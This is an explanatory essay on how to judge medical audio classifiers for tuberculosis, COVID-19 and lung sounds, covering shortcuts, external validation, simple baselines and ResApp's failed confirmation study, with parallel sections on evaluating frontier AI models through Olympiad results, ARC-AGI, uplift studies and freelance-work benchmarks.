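For each one-point rise in a country's tuberculosis rate, the average predicted risk rose by 1.20 points among people without tuberculosis and 1.30 points among people with it. Based on these figures, a Madagascan without tuberculosis would get a predicted risk about 38 points higher, on average, than a Tanzanian without it. The tuberculosis rate accounted for 95% of the variation between the country averages for people without the disease, and 89% for people with it.

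Those percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. The paper doesn't state how many countries are in the regression, but the modelling used three, so each line was apparently fitted to three points. With three unrelated points, a straight line would fit as well as the 95% one about one time in seven. Both lines also come from the same classifier and countries, so they are hardly separate evidence.

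The slopes of the lines are more informative. A program that recognised only the country, trained on equal numbers of positive and negative coughs, would predict a risk of about 24% for everyone in Tanzania, 52% in Vietnam and 60% in Madagascar. The slope would be about 1.15 both for people with the disease and for people without it, which is close to what the researchers found.

The same program would have an AUC of about 0.63 for detecting tuberculosis across the three countries. The CODA-trained classifiers in the main comparison scored 0.63 and 0.64 within CODA. The researchers had balanced their training data by country as well as diagnosis, which should have discouraged the classifiers from relying on country, but a classifier could reach similar scores without any information about the disease.

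Both slopes fell to 0.33 with a more cautious design that balanced the countries, ignored frequencies above 8,000 Hz, cut away the sound around each cough and used a different network. Because the design made all four changes at once, it is impossible to say which helped most.

A prediction can reasonably depend on the local disease rate. A doctor in Madagascar should be quicker to suspect tuberculosis than one in a country where it is rare. But a classifier that estimates the rate from how a phone's recordings sound will apply Madagascar's rate to Tanzanian patients if their clinic uses the same phone model.

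### The same cough on four devices

In CODA, the effect of the phone cannot be separated from the effect of the country. The Zambian recordings provide the clearest evidence on device effects, because an audio recorder and three phone models often captured the same cough. Those recordings share the same person, room and diagnosis, and differ only in the device.

Zhang and colleagues trained a network on recordings from one device and tested it on recordings of new people from each device. Scores were generally lower when the test device differed from the training device. They then trained on three devices and tested on the fourth. When the audio recorder was the test device, training on a single phone gave AUCs of 0.675, 0.655 and 0.725, and training on all three phones gave 0.732. The benefit remained when they cut the combined training set to the size of a single phone's, so it came from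 the variety of devices rather than from extra data.

The gain is about 0.05 over the average phone but only 0.007 over the best one. The recorder was used on roughly 210 people, about 34 of them with tuberculosis, so a difference of 0.007 is not meaningful. The best device to train on was one of the phones, not the professional recorder, perhaps because that phone's recordings were more like those of the other devices.

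Changing the recording device had a fairly small effect. The main Zambian network was trained on the three phones, and its AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.72 on the recorder. On CODA it fell to 0.58. The CODA phones may have differed more from the Zambian ones than the recorder did, but microphones seem unlikely to explain most of the fall on CODA.

### Eleven classifiers in Lima

Most of the studies so far trained new classifiers, so they don't show how the published ones would have done. The CODA competition allows a more direct check. In *Accelerating cough-based algorithms for pulmonary tuberculosis screening*, Jaganath and colleagues (2025) describe scoring the entries on an "independent test set". But its recordings came from the same seven-country collection as the training data, so this was internal validation.

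*External validation of cough-based algorithms for pulmonary tuberculosis screening* (2026) reports tests of 11 of the competition's models on 303 coughing adults at health facilities in Lima, Peru. Their AUCs fell from 0.689–0.743 in the competition to 0.480–0.615 in Lima. The new recordings followed a closely matched protocol, so a change of method doesn't obviously explain the drop. The competition's best model was still the best in Lima, which hints that some of what it had learned carried over, although its AUC of 0.615 is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

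### COVID-19 classifiers on other people's recordings

COVID-19 studies show the same pattern, with larger falls. In *Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Audio Models for COVID-19 Detection*, de Brito, de Souza and colleagues (2025) trained four networks on each of two public cough collections, Coswara from India and the crowdsourced COUGHVID. They first balanced infected and uninfected people by age and gender as far as the data allowed. They also excluded people with other illnesses, so they compared infected people only with healthy ones. This should have made the task easy, since a program that detects any illness would do well.

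The networks trained on COUGHVID had AUCs of 0.43 to 0.50 on Coswara, which is no better than guessing, but they had scored only 0.58 to 0.63 on COUGHVID itself. The drop was larger for the best network trained on Coswara, which scored 0.82 on Coswara and 0.51 on COUGHVID. It labelled 22 of 432 COUGHVID recordings as infected, although half of the 432 were.

The other three networks trained on Coswara scored 0.58, 0.60 and 0.68 on COUGHVID. The 0.68 was the best result there, but it mostly shows how noisy these small tests are and shouldn't count as a partial success. The same network had scored 0.33 on Coswara, which is worse than guessing, and had labelled everyone in that dataset as uninfected.

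An earlier study by Islam, Chowdhury and Kabir, which de Brito and colleagues cite, started with higher scores. Its AUC fell from 0.92 on Coswara to 0.53 when tested on COUGHVID, and from 0.93 on COUGHVID to 0.57 when tested on Coswara. De Brito and colleagues suspect that differences in age and gender raised the original scores. But when they undid their own balancing, their best network gained only 0.03 on each collection, so age and gender can explain at most a small part of such scores.

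### Why a failed transfer has several explanations

A fall like this can happen whether or not the classifier was using a shortcut. The invented phone detector would do no better than guessing in any study where nobody uses the hospital tablet, but a classifier that detects a real sign of disease can fail just as badly.

Suppose a classifier detects a rattle that is present in 60% of tuberculosis patients and 20% of other coughing people. Its AUC is (1 + 0.60 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.70, by the formula for a yes-or-no cue. In another city, patients come to the clinic earlier, so only 35% of them have the rattle. Bronchitis is more common there, and 30% of the coughing people without tuberculosis have the rattle too. The AUC in that city is about 0.53, even though the classifier uses no shortcut and detects the rattle as accurately as before.

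Wrong labels also lower the score. If the mistakes are unrelated to the sound, the effect is simple:

measured AUC = 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b)

Here a is the share of people labelled infected who are actually uninfected, and b is the share of people labelled uninfected who are actually infected. A classifier with a true AUC of 0.80 would score 0.65 on a dataset where 40% of the positive labels and 10% of the negative ones are wrong. Wrong labels are a less plausible explanation for a large drop. To reduce a true AUC of 0.92 to 0.53, a and b would have to add up to about 0.93, which would make the labels almost uninformative.

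Zimmer, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *Cough acoustic analysis using artificial intelligence for COVID-19 detection*, largely removed the problem of labels by testing all 605 adults they recorded in Lima and Montreal for the virus's genetic material in a laboratory. A classifier trained and tested in Lima had an AUC of 0.71, and one trained and tested in Montreal had an AUC of 0.53. Each did poorly in the other city. The Montreal classifier's failure in Lima is uninformative, because it had learned almost nothing that could transfer. The researchers attribute the failures to differences between the populations, and they found that people with other respiratory diseases got different COVID-19 scores in the two cities. This finding is consistent with the rattle example, but also with a difference in rooms or equipment.

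Zhang and colleagues put more of the blame on recording conditions, partly because a model using only routine facts such as age and weight loss transferred more steadily than one using sound. This comparison is suggestive, but coughs could vary more between populations than weight loss does. They concede that they can't fully separate the causes. They also note that many of their external scores were above 0.50, which suggests that coughs contain some information about tuberculosis.

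A failed transfer is still enough to reject the claim that the classifier is ready for use in the new place, and a clinic in Lima doesn't need to know which explanation is right. A researcher who wants to know whether the disease has an audible signature needs an experiment like the Zambian one, which changes one thing and keeps the rest the same.

### When a successful transfer misleads

A good score on a second dataset is reassuring only if that dataset doesn't share the flaws of the first. If two hospitals record infected patients on the ward and healthy people at home, a program that detects the echo of a ward will do well at both. The UK study had a mild form of this problem, since infected people were more likely to have symptoms among both the earlier and later volunteers.

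The external dataset can also be flawed. In one test in Pavel and Ciocoiu's *Tuberculosis Detection from Cough Recordings Using Bag-of-Words Classifiers* (2025), all 315 people with tuberculosis came from one collection and all 315 healthy people came from another. Any audible difference between the two collections therefore separates the sick from the healthy perfectly. A classifier that responds to background noise might label one collection positive and the other negative, and its score would be excellent or terrible depending on which collection it labelled positive. Even though the classifier hasn't trained on these data, its score is almost impossible to interpret.

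Other researchers have tried to rule out such cues within a single study. *AI-enabled tuberculosis screening in a high-burden setting using cough sound analysis* (2025) reports that a model combining coughs with demographic and clinical data reached 90.3% sensitivity and 73.1% specificity in Zambia. Its performance held up across background noise levels, recording times and devices, and the researchers conclude that it was detecting the disease. These checks make several shortcuts less likely, but they only cover conditions the researchers recorded. The researchers call for external validation in other regions before clinics use the model.

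### Training a network to ignore the source

Some training methods are supposed to make a classifier work on unfamiliar data. One of them, domain-adversarial training, adds a second network trained to predict the source of each recording from the classifier's internal features. Training penalizes the classifier when that prediction is right, so it learns features from which the source is hard to predict. If the phone and the room are also hard to predict from those features, the classifier should have fewer shortcuts.

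Zhang and colleagues tried several established methods of this general kind and found no consistent improvement on external data. They suggest, plausibly, that when most patients come from one source and most healthy people from another, features that reveal the disease also reveal the source, so the methods discourage the model from using them. These methods need several large sources with a similar mix of sick and healthy people, and a dataset like that would have had fewer shortcuts in the first place.

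Jeong and Kim (2025), in *Patient Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for Lung Sound Classification Using Mobile Phone*, got a similar result with children's lung sounds. They had 2,701 phone recordings and wanted to use 8,724 stethoscope recordings to improve a classifier for phone recordings. The mean of sensitivity and specificity was 84.1% after training on the phone recordings alone, 83.9% with the stethoscope recordings added, and 83.7% when domain-adversarial training was used as well. Their own method, which pulls together the features of recordings that have the same label but come from different patients or devices, reached 86.3%. The phone recordings came from only 63 children, so a lead of about two points could be luck. All the classifiers had also trained on phone recordings, so none of these figures measures performance on an unfamiliar device.

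Training on several devices helped in Zambia, where each device recorded both patients and people without tuberculosis. Adding a device that recorded only patients would give the classifier another shortcut.

### The 2026 Mathematical Olympiad

Evaluators can test a frontier model on questions that first appeared after its training data ended, which it can't have memorised. This serves the same purpose as testing a cough classifier on data from a second hospital. Developers usually publish the date when the training data ends, called the knowledge cutoff. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a report on the launch of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, gives that model's cutoff as May 2026.

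*MathArena* (2025) applies the idea systematically by testing models on mathematics competitions as soon as the problems come out. By the time of its report, it had tested about 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions. The best models outperformed the top 1% of human participants overall, but scored below 40% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that requires written proofs. Writing a proof is a different task from finding a number, and the low score can't be a sign of contamination in the other competitions, since those problems were also new.

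The July 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad in Shanghai had six new problems worth seven points each. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored 42 out of 42. The best AI systems had scored 35 the year before. Huawei's system also scored 42, and China.com's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题* (2026) quotes the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score.

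This is about as good as external validation gets. Nobody had published the problems in advance, a proof is hard to guess, and the score was perfect, so there is no drop in performance to explain.

The result also holds for publicly available models, not only for systems that companies specially prepared. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, a post by a maker of coding software, lists scores for eight such models on the same problems, from 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 41 for Claude Fable 5 down to 16 for a small Qwen model, which equals the median human contestant. These are each model's best scores, so a single attempt could score lower. The weaker models lost most of their points on problems 2, 3 and 6, where the median contestant also got one point or none. The new problems therefore separated strong models from weak ones, mostly on the questions that people find hard.

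The perfect scores establish only that the systems can solve Olympiad problems. Each year's problems are new, but they come from the same four branches of mathematics and have short statements and known solutions. Developers have also been preparing models for them for years. Huawei's entry could use outside tools for algebra and geometry, and Zhong (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌*, notes that the company built it for competitions and that it was not a general-purpose model.

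A new result can also add less than its news coverage suggests. After the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argued that a Google model's success only fulfilled the potential earlier models had already shown in a similar American contest. That makes the success less surprising but more believable, because results on several sets of unseen problems agree.

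### Research problems and harder successors

Problems from a new source are a more demanding check than problems from a new year of the same contest. For the First Proof project, mathematicians collected ten problems from research across many subjects and paid experts to grade the answers. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports the results of the June 2026 round. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five of the ten essentially right. A system that two universities had built around the same model got six or seven. That system could consult other companies' models when it was stuck.

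The scores are ranges because some proofs had gaps that were on the border between minor and serious. Stronger models have come out since June, so these figures are a poor guide to what AI can do in mathematics now, but they are still useful to compare with Olympiad results. Models of about the same generation got nearly every point on new Olympiad problems and about half of new research problems, so the Olympiad result alone would not have justified calling them "good at mathematics". The two-problem difference between the systems also shows that a low score on a new test may partly reflect how the testers ran the model.

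Scores fell much further on the latest version of ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests from the organisation ARC Prize. In the first two versions, a model sees a few examples of a coloured grid changing and has to work out the rule. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the first version, 88.3% on the second and 30.2% on the third, all at the same reasoning effort. The 30.2% was still the highest score any model had achieved on the third version at the time.

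A fall of 58 points from one version to the next could mean that developers had trained their models for the old puzzles, or that the third version is harder, as its designers intended. The third version puts the model in interactive environments where it has to discover the rules by acting, so it is not just a new set of the same kind of question. The rattle in the second city presented the same difficulty, because the people changed along with the dataset.

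A fall in score is easier to interpret when the new questions are close equivalents of the old ones. Xiao and Cheng made this kind of comparison and found a 33.4-point gap between reworded and newly written questions. But the gap comes from an old model that researchers had contaminated on purpose, so it doesn't show how large such falls are in current models.

When new questions are not close equivalents of the original ones, evaluators can check whether a model that improves on one test also improves on another that developers have had less reason to train for. Opus 5's improvement on ARC-AGI-3 only partly passes this check, because the model improved far less on a separate test called Witness, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Ning, whose comparison the article describes, expects developers to put the most training effort into ARC-AGI-3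 first because it is the prominent target. Ning expects the ability to broaden later, as happened with programming.

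## Comparison with simple baselines and usefulness in practice

A classifier can pass an external test and still be useless if a simpler method works as well. For COVID-19, the simpler method was asking people about their symptoms.

### Recordings and questionnaires

Coppock and colleagues compared recordings with a questionnaire on a test set that resembled the general population more closely than their volunteers did. They selected people so that 65% of the infected and 20% of the uninfected had symptoms, with the same mix of ages and genders in both groups. The first program they tested used only the recording. The second used only answers about symptoms, long-term lung conditions, age, gender, ethnicity and smoking. The third used those answers and the audio classifier's output.

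| Information used | AUC | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | 0.733 | 0.717–0.748 |
| Questionnaire | 0.757 | 0.743–0.771 |
| Both | 0.787 | 0.772–0.801 |

An even simpler program would predict infection for anyone who answers yes to "Do you have any symptoms?" With these shares, as in the invented town, its AUC is about 0.73, and the audio classifier did about as well.

The researchers repeated the comparison on the University of Cambridge's data, where the questionnaire had an AUC of 0.81. Using coughs, their transformer scored 0.68 and Han and colleagues' own network scored 0.66. In that collection, 84% of the infected and 49% of the uninfected had symptoms, so asking only whether someone had symptoms would score about 0.68 if the test set had the same proportions. The networks' scores are what one would expect if they were detecting little besides symptoms, though this doesn't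 prove that they were.

The questionnaire's lead was larger on the Cambridge data, perhaps partly because the Cambridge version included fever and loss of taste or smell. The UK survey also covered these symptoms, but the program for the UK data used neither. With them, the questionnaire might have scored above 0.757, and the recording might have added less to it.

Adding the recording raised the AUC by 0.03. This gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, because the test set was large and all the models ranked the same people. But some of it could come from symptoms that another question would have caught, or from audible differences between the two recruitment programmes, which the researchers did not balance in this test set.

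Even a real gain of 0.03 in AUC may not matter in practice. AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a screening programme uses only one. When Coppock and colleagues calculated the practical value of each classifier at its best threshold, adding audio helped in some settings, while the questionnaire alone did better in others.

### The value of a test result

To calculate that practical value, the researchers gave each of the four possible outcomes a value, u, and weighted it by how often it occurs. The expected utility (EU) of testing one person is:

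EU = π × [(u₁₁ − u₀₁) × sensitivity + u₀₁] + (1 − π) × [(u₀₀ − u₁₀) × specificity + u₁₀]

Here π is the share of people who are infected. The first digit after each u is the prediction and the second is the truth, with 1 meaning infected, so u₁₀ is the value of a false alarm.

Coppock and colleagues measure value in infections prevented. An infected person who isolates prevents R infections, the number they would otherwise have caused. Isolation has a cost, ε, whether or not the person is infected. A missed case costs δ, the extra infections that result if the person becomes less careful after a negative result. Correctly clearing someone is worth zero. If δ is also zero, the formula reduces to:

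EU = R × (share of people both infected and flagged) − ε × (share of people flagged)

Suppose a health service tests 10,000 people, 2% of whom are infected, using a classifier with the 65% sensitivity and 69% specificity that Han and colleagues reported. The classifier flags 130 of the 200 infected people and 3,038 of the 9,800 uninfected. If R is 1 and everyone who is flagged isolates, this prevents 130 infections.

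If isolating one person is as bad as 0.02 infections, isolating 3,168 people does as much harm as 63 infections. The net benefit is then 67 infections, or about +0.007 per person tested. If isolation is instead as bad as 0.2 infections, the same classifier with the same AUC does harm equal to 634 infections, for a net loss of 504, or about −0.050 per person.

| Policy for 10,000 people | Infected people isolated | Everyone isolated | Net benefit, cost 0.02 | Net benefit, cost 0.2 |
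|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio classifier | 130 | 3,168 | +67 | −504 |
| "Any symptoms?" | 130 | 2,090 | +88 | −288 |
| Isolate everybody | 200 | 10,000 | 0 | −1,800 |

The table slightly disadvantages the audio classifier. Han and colleagues measured its specificity on data in which about half of the uninfected people had symptoms, and the classifier would probably raise fewer false alarms in a population where only 20% do.

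Only 4.1% of the people the classifier flags are infected, so with R at 1, the test is worthwhile only if isolating one person does less harm than 0.041 infections. The result also depends on how common the disease is. If 20% of the 10,000 were infected, the same classifier would produce a net benefit of 544 even at the higher value for the harm of isolation.

A health service could raise the threshold when isolation is costly. But with 2% of people infected and a cost of 0.2, a threshold is worth using only if it flags infected people more than 12 times as often as uninfected people. The threshold in the example flags them about twice as often. If no threshold exceeds a ratio of 12, the best policy is not to use the test.

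The example also leaves out false reassurance. If each of the 70 missed cases caused another 0.25 infections, a value Coppock and colleagues also tried, the benefit at the lower cost would fall from 67 to about 49.

### Baselines for tuberculosis and children's lung sounds

Zhang and colleagues compared their tuberculosis classifiers with a simple statistical model that used no sound, only nine facts that clinics routinely collect: age, sex, smoking, HIV status, previous tuberculosis, cough duration, fever, weight loss and night sweats.

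Trained on the Zambian data, this model had an AUC of 0.75 there, almost the same as the audio network's 0.76. On the CODA collection, it scored 0.66, while the audio network fell to 0.58. In all tests outside its training dataset, its AUC was between 0.65 and 0.71. These scores are modest, but the answers cost very little to collect. The audio network did better in one external test, with an AUC of 0.74, but that was the test with only five or six people without tuberculosis.

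This comparison doesn't show whether adding a cough recording to the nine facts would work better than the facts alone. A weak classifier can still help if it captures information that the facts miss, so the useful experiment is to add the recording to the clinical model and test the combination in a new place.

A baseline can be a method that no one would use in a clinic. In *Patient-level validation of a foundation-model pipeline for pediatric lung sounds*, Akbasli and Serin (2026) compared their classifier with one that used only how long each sound lasted. They used 19,693 short stretches of breathing from 736 children at a hospital in Shanghai. Physicians had marked where each stretch began and ended and labelled it as normal or as containing sounds such as crackles or wheezes. The classifier predicted whether a stretch was abnormal, what kind of sound it contained, and whether the child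 had pneumonia, a bronchial disease such as asthma, or neither.

| AUC by information used | Abnormal or normal | Kind of sound | Disease group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Duration of the sound | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Full model | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.58 |

Duration works as a cue because 71% of the abnormal sounds were in the shortest third. Duration partly reflects where physicians drew the boundaries, so a classifier could score 0.78 without recognising any crackles. Without the duration baseline, that score would look respectable for an audio classifier.

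Before the final analysis, Akbasli and Serin wrote down what result each claim would require. They would call the recognition of sounds robust only if the lower end of the uncertainty range for its AUC was above the AUC for duration alone, and it was, by a wide margin. Because the amount of padding reveals a clip's duration, they also retrained part of the model on clips that included the surrounding audio instead of padding, and the scores hardly changed.

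The model still depended partly on length. It caught 89% of abnormal sounds in the shortest third but only 53% in the longest third. It also needed physicians to mark the sounds first, which nobody does in an ordinary examination.

For disease, the full model's AUC was 0.067 higher than the AUC for age and sex alone, a statistically clear difference. A study that made only this comparison could have reported a success. But the model did not clearly beat duration, and it chose the right disease group for only 46% of the children, while always answering "pneumonia" would have been right for 60%. The researchers reported disease prediction as "not demonstrated" because they had decided to do so unless the model beat both the age-and-sex baseline and this constant answer.

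The accuracy requirement was hard to meet because the model was trained to give rare and common diseases equal weight. Without that weighting, accuracy rose to 58%, still below the 60% from always answering "pneumonia".

One likely reason the model was better at recognising sounds than diagnosing pneumonia is that a crackle can be heard in the recording, whereas the diagnosis also depends on fever, breathing rate, oxygen levels and often an X-ray. The labels may also have made diagnosis harder, because every sound was labelled with the child's diagnosis, even when the sound was normal. Whatever the reasons, the model's success at recognising sounds was not evidence that it could diagnose the disease.

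### Novices with and without a model

A frontier model's benchmark score also needs a baseline. If a model gives someone instructions they could have found with a search engine, its answer may be correct without making the person any more capable.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring this gain directly. Their concern is misuse, so they define uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. They recommend comparing three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model on its own, and people working with the model. Without the model-only condition, researchers can't tell whether the person contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer.

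Their main measure is a ratio:

uplift = performance with the model / performance with ordinary tools

The ratio is easy to understand but can mislead when few people succeed without the model. If the success rate rises from 1% to 5%, the uplift is 5, while a rise from 50% to 100% gives an uplift of 2, although it adds far more successes. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that the model has made something newly possible, but it could also happen by chance in a small control group. They criticise existing studies, including some by AI companies, for small samples and missing control groups.

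The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that people without a scientific background were significantly more likely to write a workable laboratory plan with a frontier model than with the internet alone. Because the comparison group had the internet, the result is better evidence of a practical gain than a high score on biology questions would be.

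A plan is only part of the work. The institute also reports that novices with access to a model could succeed at difficult practical tasks in a laboratory, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The second finding is weaker evidence that the model helped, because careful or motivated people may both ask more questions and do better laboratory work.

### Finished freelance work

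Another way to measure usefulness is to check whether a client would accept the finished work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of this kind, with 240 projects in areas such as architecture, video production, game development and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, any files needed for the job, and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

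Three human judges compare each piece of the model's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The researchers first tried detailed lists of criteria but found that work could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards.

In October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Those projects were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%, so the agent mostly succeeded on cheaper ones. Many failures were basic, with 17.6% of the agents' submissions containing corrupt or unusable files and 35.7% incomplete.

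The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The agreement rate is therefore poor evidence that the judges could recognise acceptable work. The researchers also rechecked every submission the judges had accepted, which is more reassuring.

Scores then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November. The next best model in Anthropic's comparison scored 21.3%.

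Part of the rise since 2025 may come from better elicitation, meaning testers' efforts to get a model to show its full ability. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving models up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had the same improvements and scored 6.3% and 8.3%, so the improvements alone don't explain Fable 5's 15.8%. But Fable 5 also had a larger budget, $150 per project instead of $50.

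The organisation also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to match human decisions on earlier models. The AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3% respectively. It ranked the models in roughly the right order but greatly overstated how much work they could complete. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file.

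The success rate also affects the cost, much as false alarms do in medical screening. If every attempt by Fable 5 had used the full $150 limit, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the professionals. The true figure was lower because many attempts cost less than the limit. At a success rate of 41.3% and the same limit, the maximum would be about $363. Someone would also have to check all the work without a professional's version to compare it with.

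The index leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and its projects cover 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, so the 41.3% is not the share of all remote work that AI can do. The index also tests models working alone, so it doesn't measure how much a professional would gain by using one.

Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work show how much the standard of success matters. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on jobs that its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65% on the scoring criteria. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A model can meet 65% of the criteria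 and still produce less usable work than that score suggests, since one serious mistake can mean redoing the whole job.

### Code written and software released

Doing one task well may add little to the final product if other tasks delay it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied this using records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

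Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work independently, increased lines of code about 17-fold and commits (saved sets of changes to the code) by 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases (packaged versions of the software) rose by only 30%. The increase was smaller for measures further from writing code.

The researchers attribute this to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review changes and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weight on code and review, shows how strong this effect is:

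output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and review both start at 1, output is 1. Tripling the code without any more review raises output by 24%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

The study was not randomised, and developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project. The researchers matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and checked that the same method did not find similar effects for tools without AI. But some bias could remain, since developers starting a project write a lot of code long before they release anything, which could explain part of the gap between commits and releases.

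A 30% increase in releases would still be a large effect, and the models available now are better than those in the data. But a release is not necessarily useful to anyone. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen overall, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data cannot show which.

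## Independent confirmation and randomised trials

In most of the studies so far, the people who ran the test also chose the data, the scoring rule and the results to publish. Many were careful, but readers had to take that on trust. Researchers can strengthen a study by fixing those choices before anyone sees the result, or by giving some of the work to an outsider. The clearest example of this for cough classifiers came from a company takeover.

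### ResApp's pilot

ResApp was an Australian company that made phone software for diagnosing respiratory disease by sound. ResApp Health's *ResApp announces positive results for a new novel smartphone-based COVID-19 screening test* (2022) describes a pilot on 741 people in the United States and India, 446 of whom had tested positive by PCR. The algorithm used cough sounds and self-reported symptoms, and had an AUC of 0.93. The company said it could set a threshold that gave 92% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

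These figures came from K-fold cross-validation, in which researchers divide the participants into K groups, train the algorithm on all but one, test it on the group they left out, and repeat until they have tested every group. Each person's result comes from a version of the algorithm that was not trained on their data. But all the groups come from the same collection, so the method is no better than a random split at exposing a shortcut like the invented phone detector's.

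ResApp offered another result as proof that the algorithm was "identifying COVID-19 and not general respiratory illness". It ran the algorithm on recordings of 1,007 patients with asthma, pneumonia and other conditions, all made before the pandemic, and the algorithm classified more than 90% as negative. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody in that collection had COVID-19 and a program that never flags anyone would score 100%. Oddly, the algorithm also classified a larger share of these sick people as negative than of the uninfected people in ResApp's own pilot. The older recordings came from a different study and may have sounded different for reasons unrelated to disease.

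The announcement gives no score for the reported symptoms alone, so readers cannot tell how much of the 0.93 came from the coughs. Only 14 participants had no symptoms.

### A price that depended on the result

In April 2022, Pfizer agreed to buy ResApp for 11.5 Australian cents a share. An independent expert hired by ResApp then valued the shares at between 14.6 and 27.7 cents, with 20.7 as the preferred figure. Under new terms agreed in June and set out in ResApp Health's *Increased Scheme Consideration from Pfizer* (2022), Pfizer would pay 20.7 cents a share if a further study confirmed the pilot and 14.6 cents if it did not. Those prices valued the company at about A$180 million and A$127 million, so roughly A$53 million depended on the result.

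The higher price applied only if the algorithm reached a sensitivity of at least 86% and a specificity of at least 71%. The contract specified a version that ResApp had not retrained on the new recordings. A statistician acceptable to both companies also had to run the algorithm independently and confirm that it met both minimums.

The minimums were low enough that an algorithm as good as the pilot suggested would almost certainly have passed, even allowing for chance. The contract describes about 250 infected and 1,150 uninfected people. In groups of that size, measured sensitivity would normally be less than four percentage points from a true value of 92%, and measured specificity less than three points from a true value of 80%.

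| | Pilot | Minimum | New study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 92% | 86% | 84% |
| Specificity | 80% | 71% | 58% |

ResApp's shares fell 28.6% to 12.5 cents on the day of the announcement, according to Biotech Daily's *Resapp Fails Confirmation Target* (2022). They had been trading at 17.5 cents, about halfway between the two possible prices, so investors apparently thought the algorithm had at least an even chance of passing.

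With 250 infected people, chance could easily explain the two-point shortfall in sensitivity, but not the 13-point shortfall in specificity. Compared with the pilot, the share of infected people the algorithm missed doubled from 8% to 16%, and the share of uninfected people it flagged rose from 20% to 42%. A badly chosen threshold would have made one error more common and the other less common. Since both increased, the algorithm was worse at telling the two groups apart than it had been in the pilot. It flagged infected people 4.6 times as often as uninfected people in the pilot, but only twice as often in the new study, about the same as the audio classifier in the earlier screening example.

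ResApp Health's *Appendix 4E* (2022), which contains its annual report, calls this performance "not commercially viable".

In August, Pfizer raised its reduced offer to 20.8 cents, and ResApp Health's *Scheme of Arrangement has been Implemented* (2022) confirms that shareholders received that amount in September. Smartkarma, an investment research service, attributes the increase to opposition from small shareholders. ResApp also had other products, including a sleep apnoea app that the US drug regulator had cleared in July. The final price is therefore not evidence that the COVID-19 algorithm worked.

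### What the failure did not explain

The new study was informative because it tested a fixed algorithm on new people, against minimums that the companies had published a week before the result. It was not fully independent, since ResApp collected the recordings at its own sites and did the first analysis itself. But this makes the failure more convincing, because the company had a large financial reason to report success and recruited the new participants through the same sites in the United States and India as in the pilot. A pass would have been harder to interpret, because a shortcut present at those sites during the pilot might still have been there.

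The result did not show why the algorithm had got worse. ResApp Health said it was investigating several possible causes: new variants of the virus, changes in the other illnesses among people coming for tests, and confounders or biases in the training data. The pilot had found similar performance when Delta and Omicron were dominant, which is weak evidence against new variants as the cause. The company remained confident that COVID-19 leaves a unique signature in the sound of a cough.

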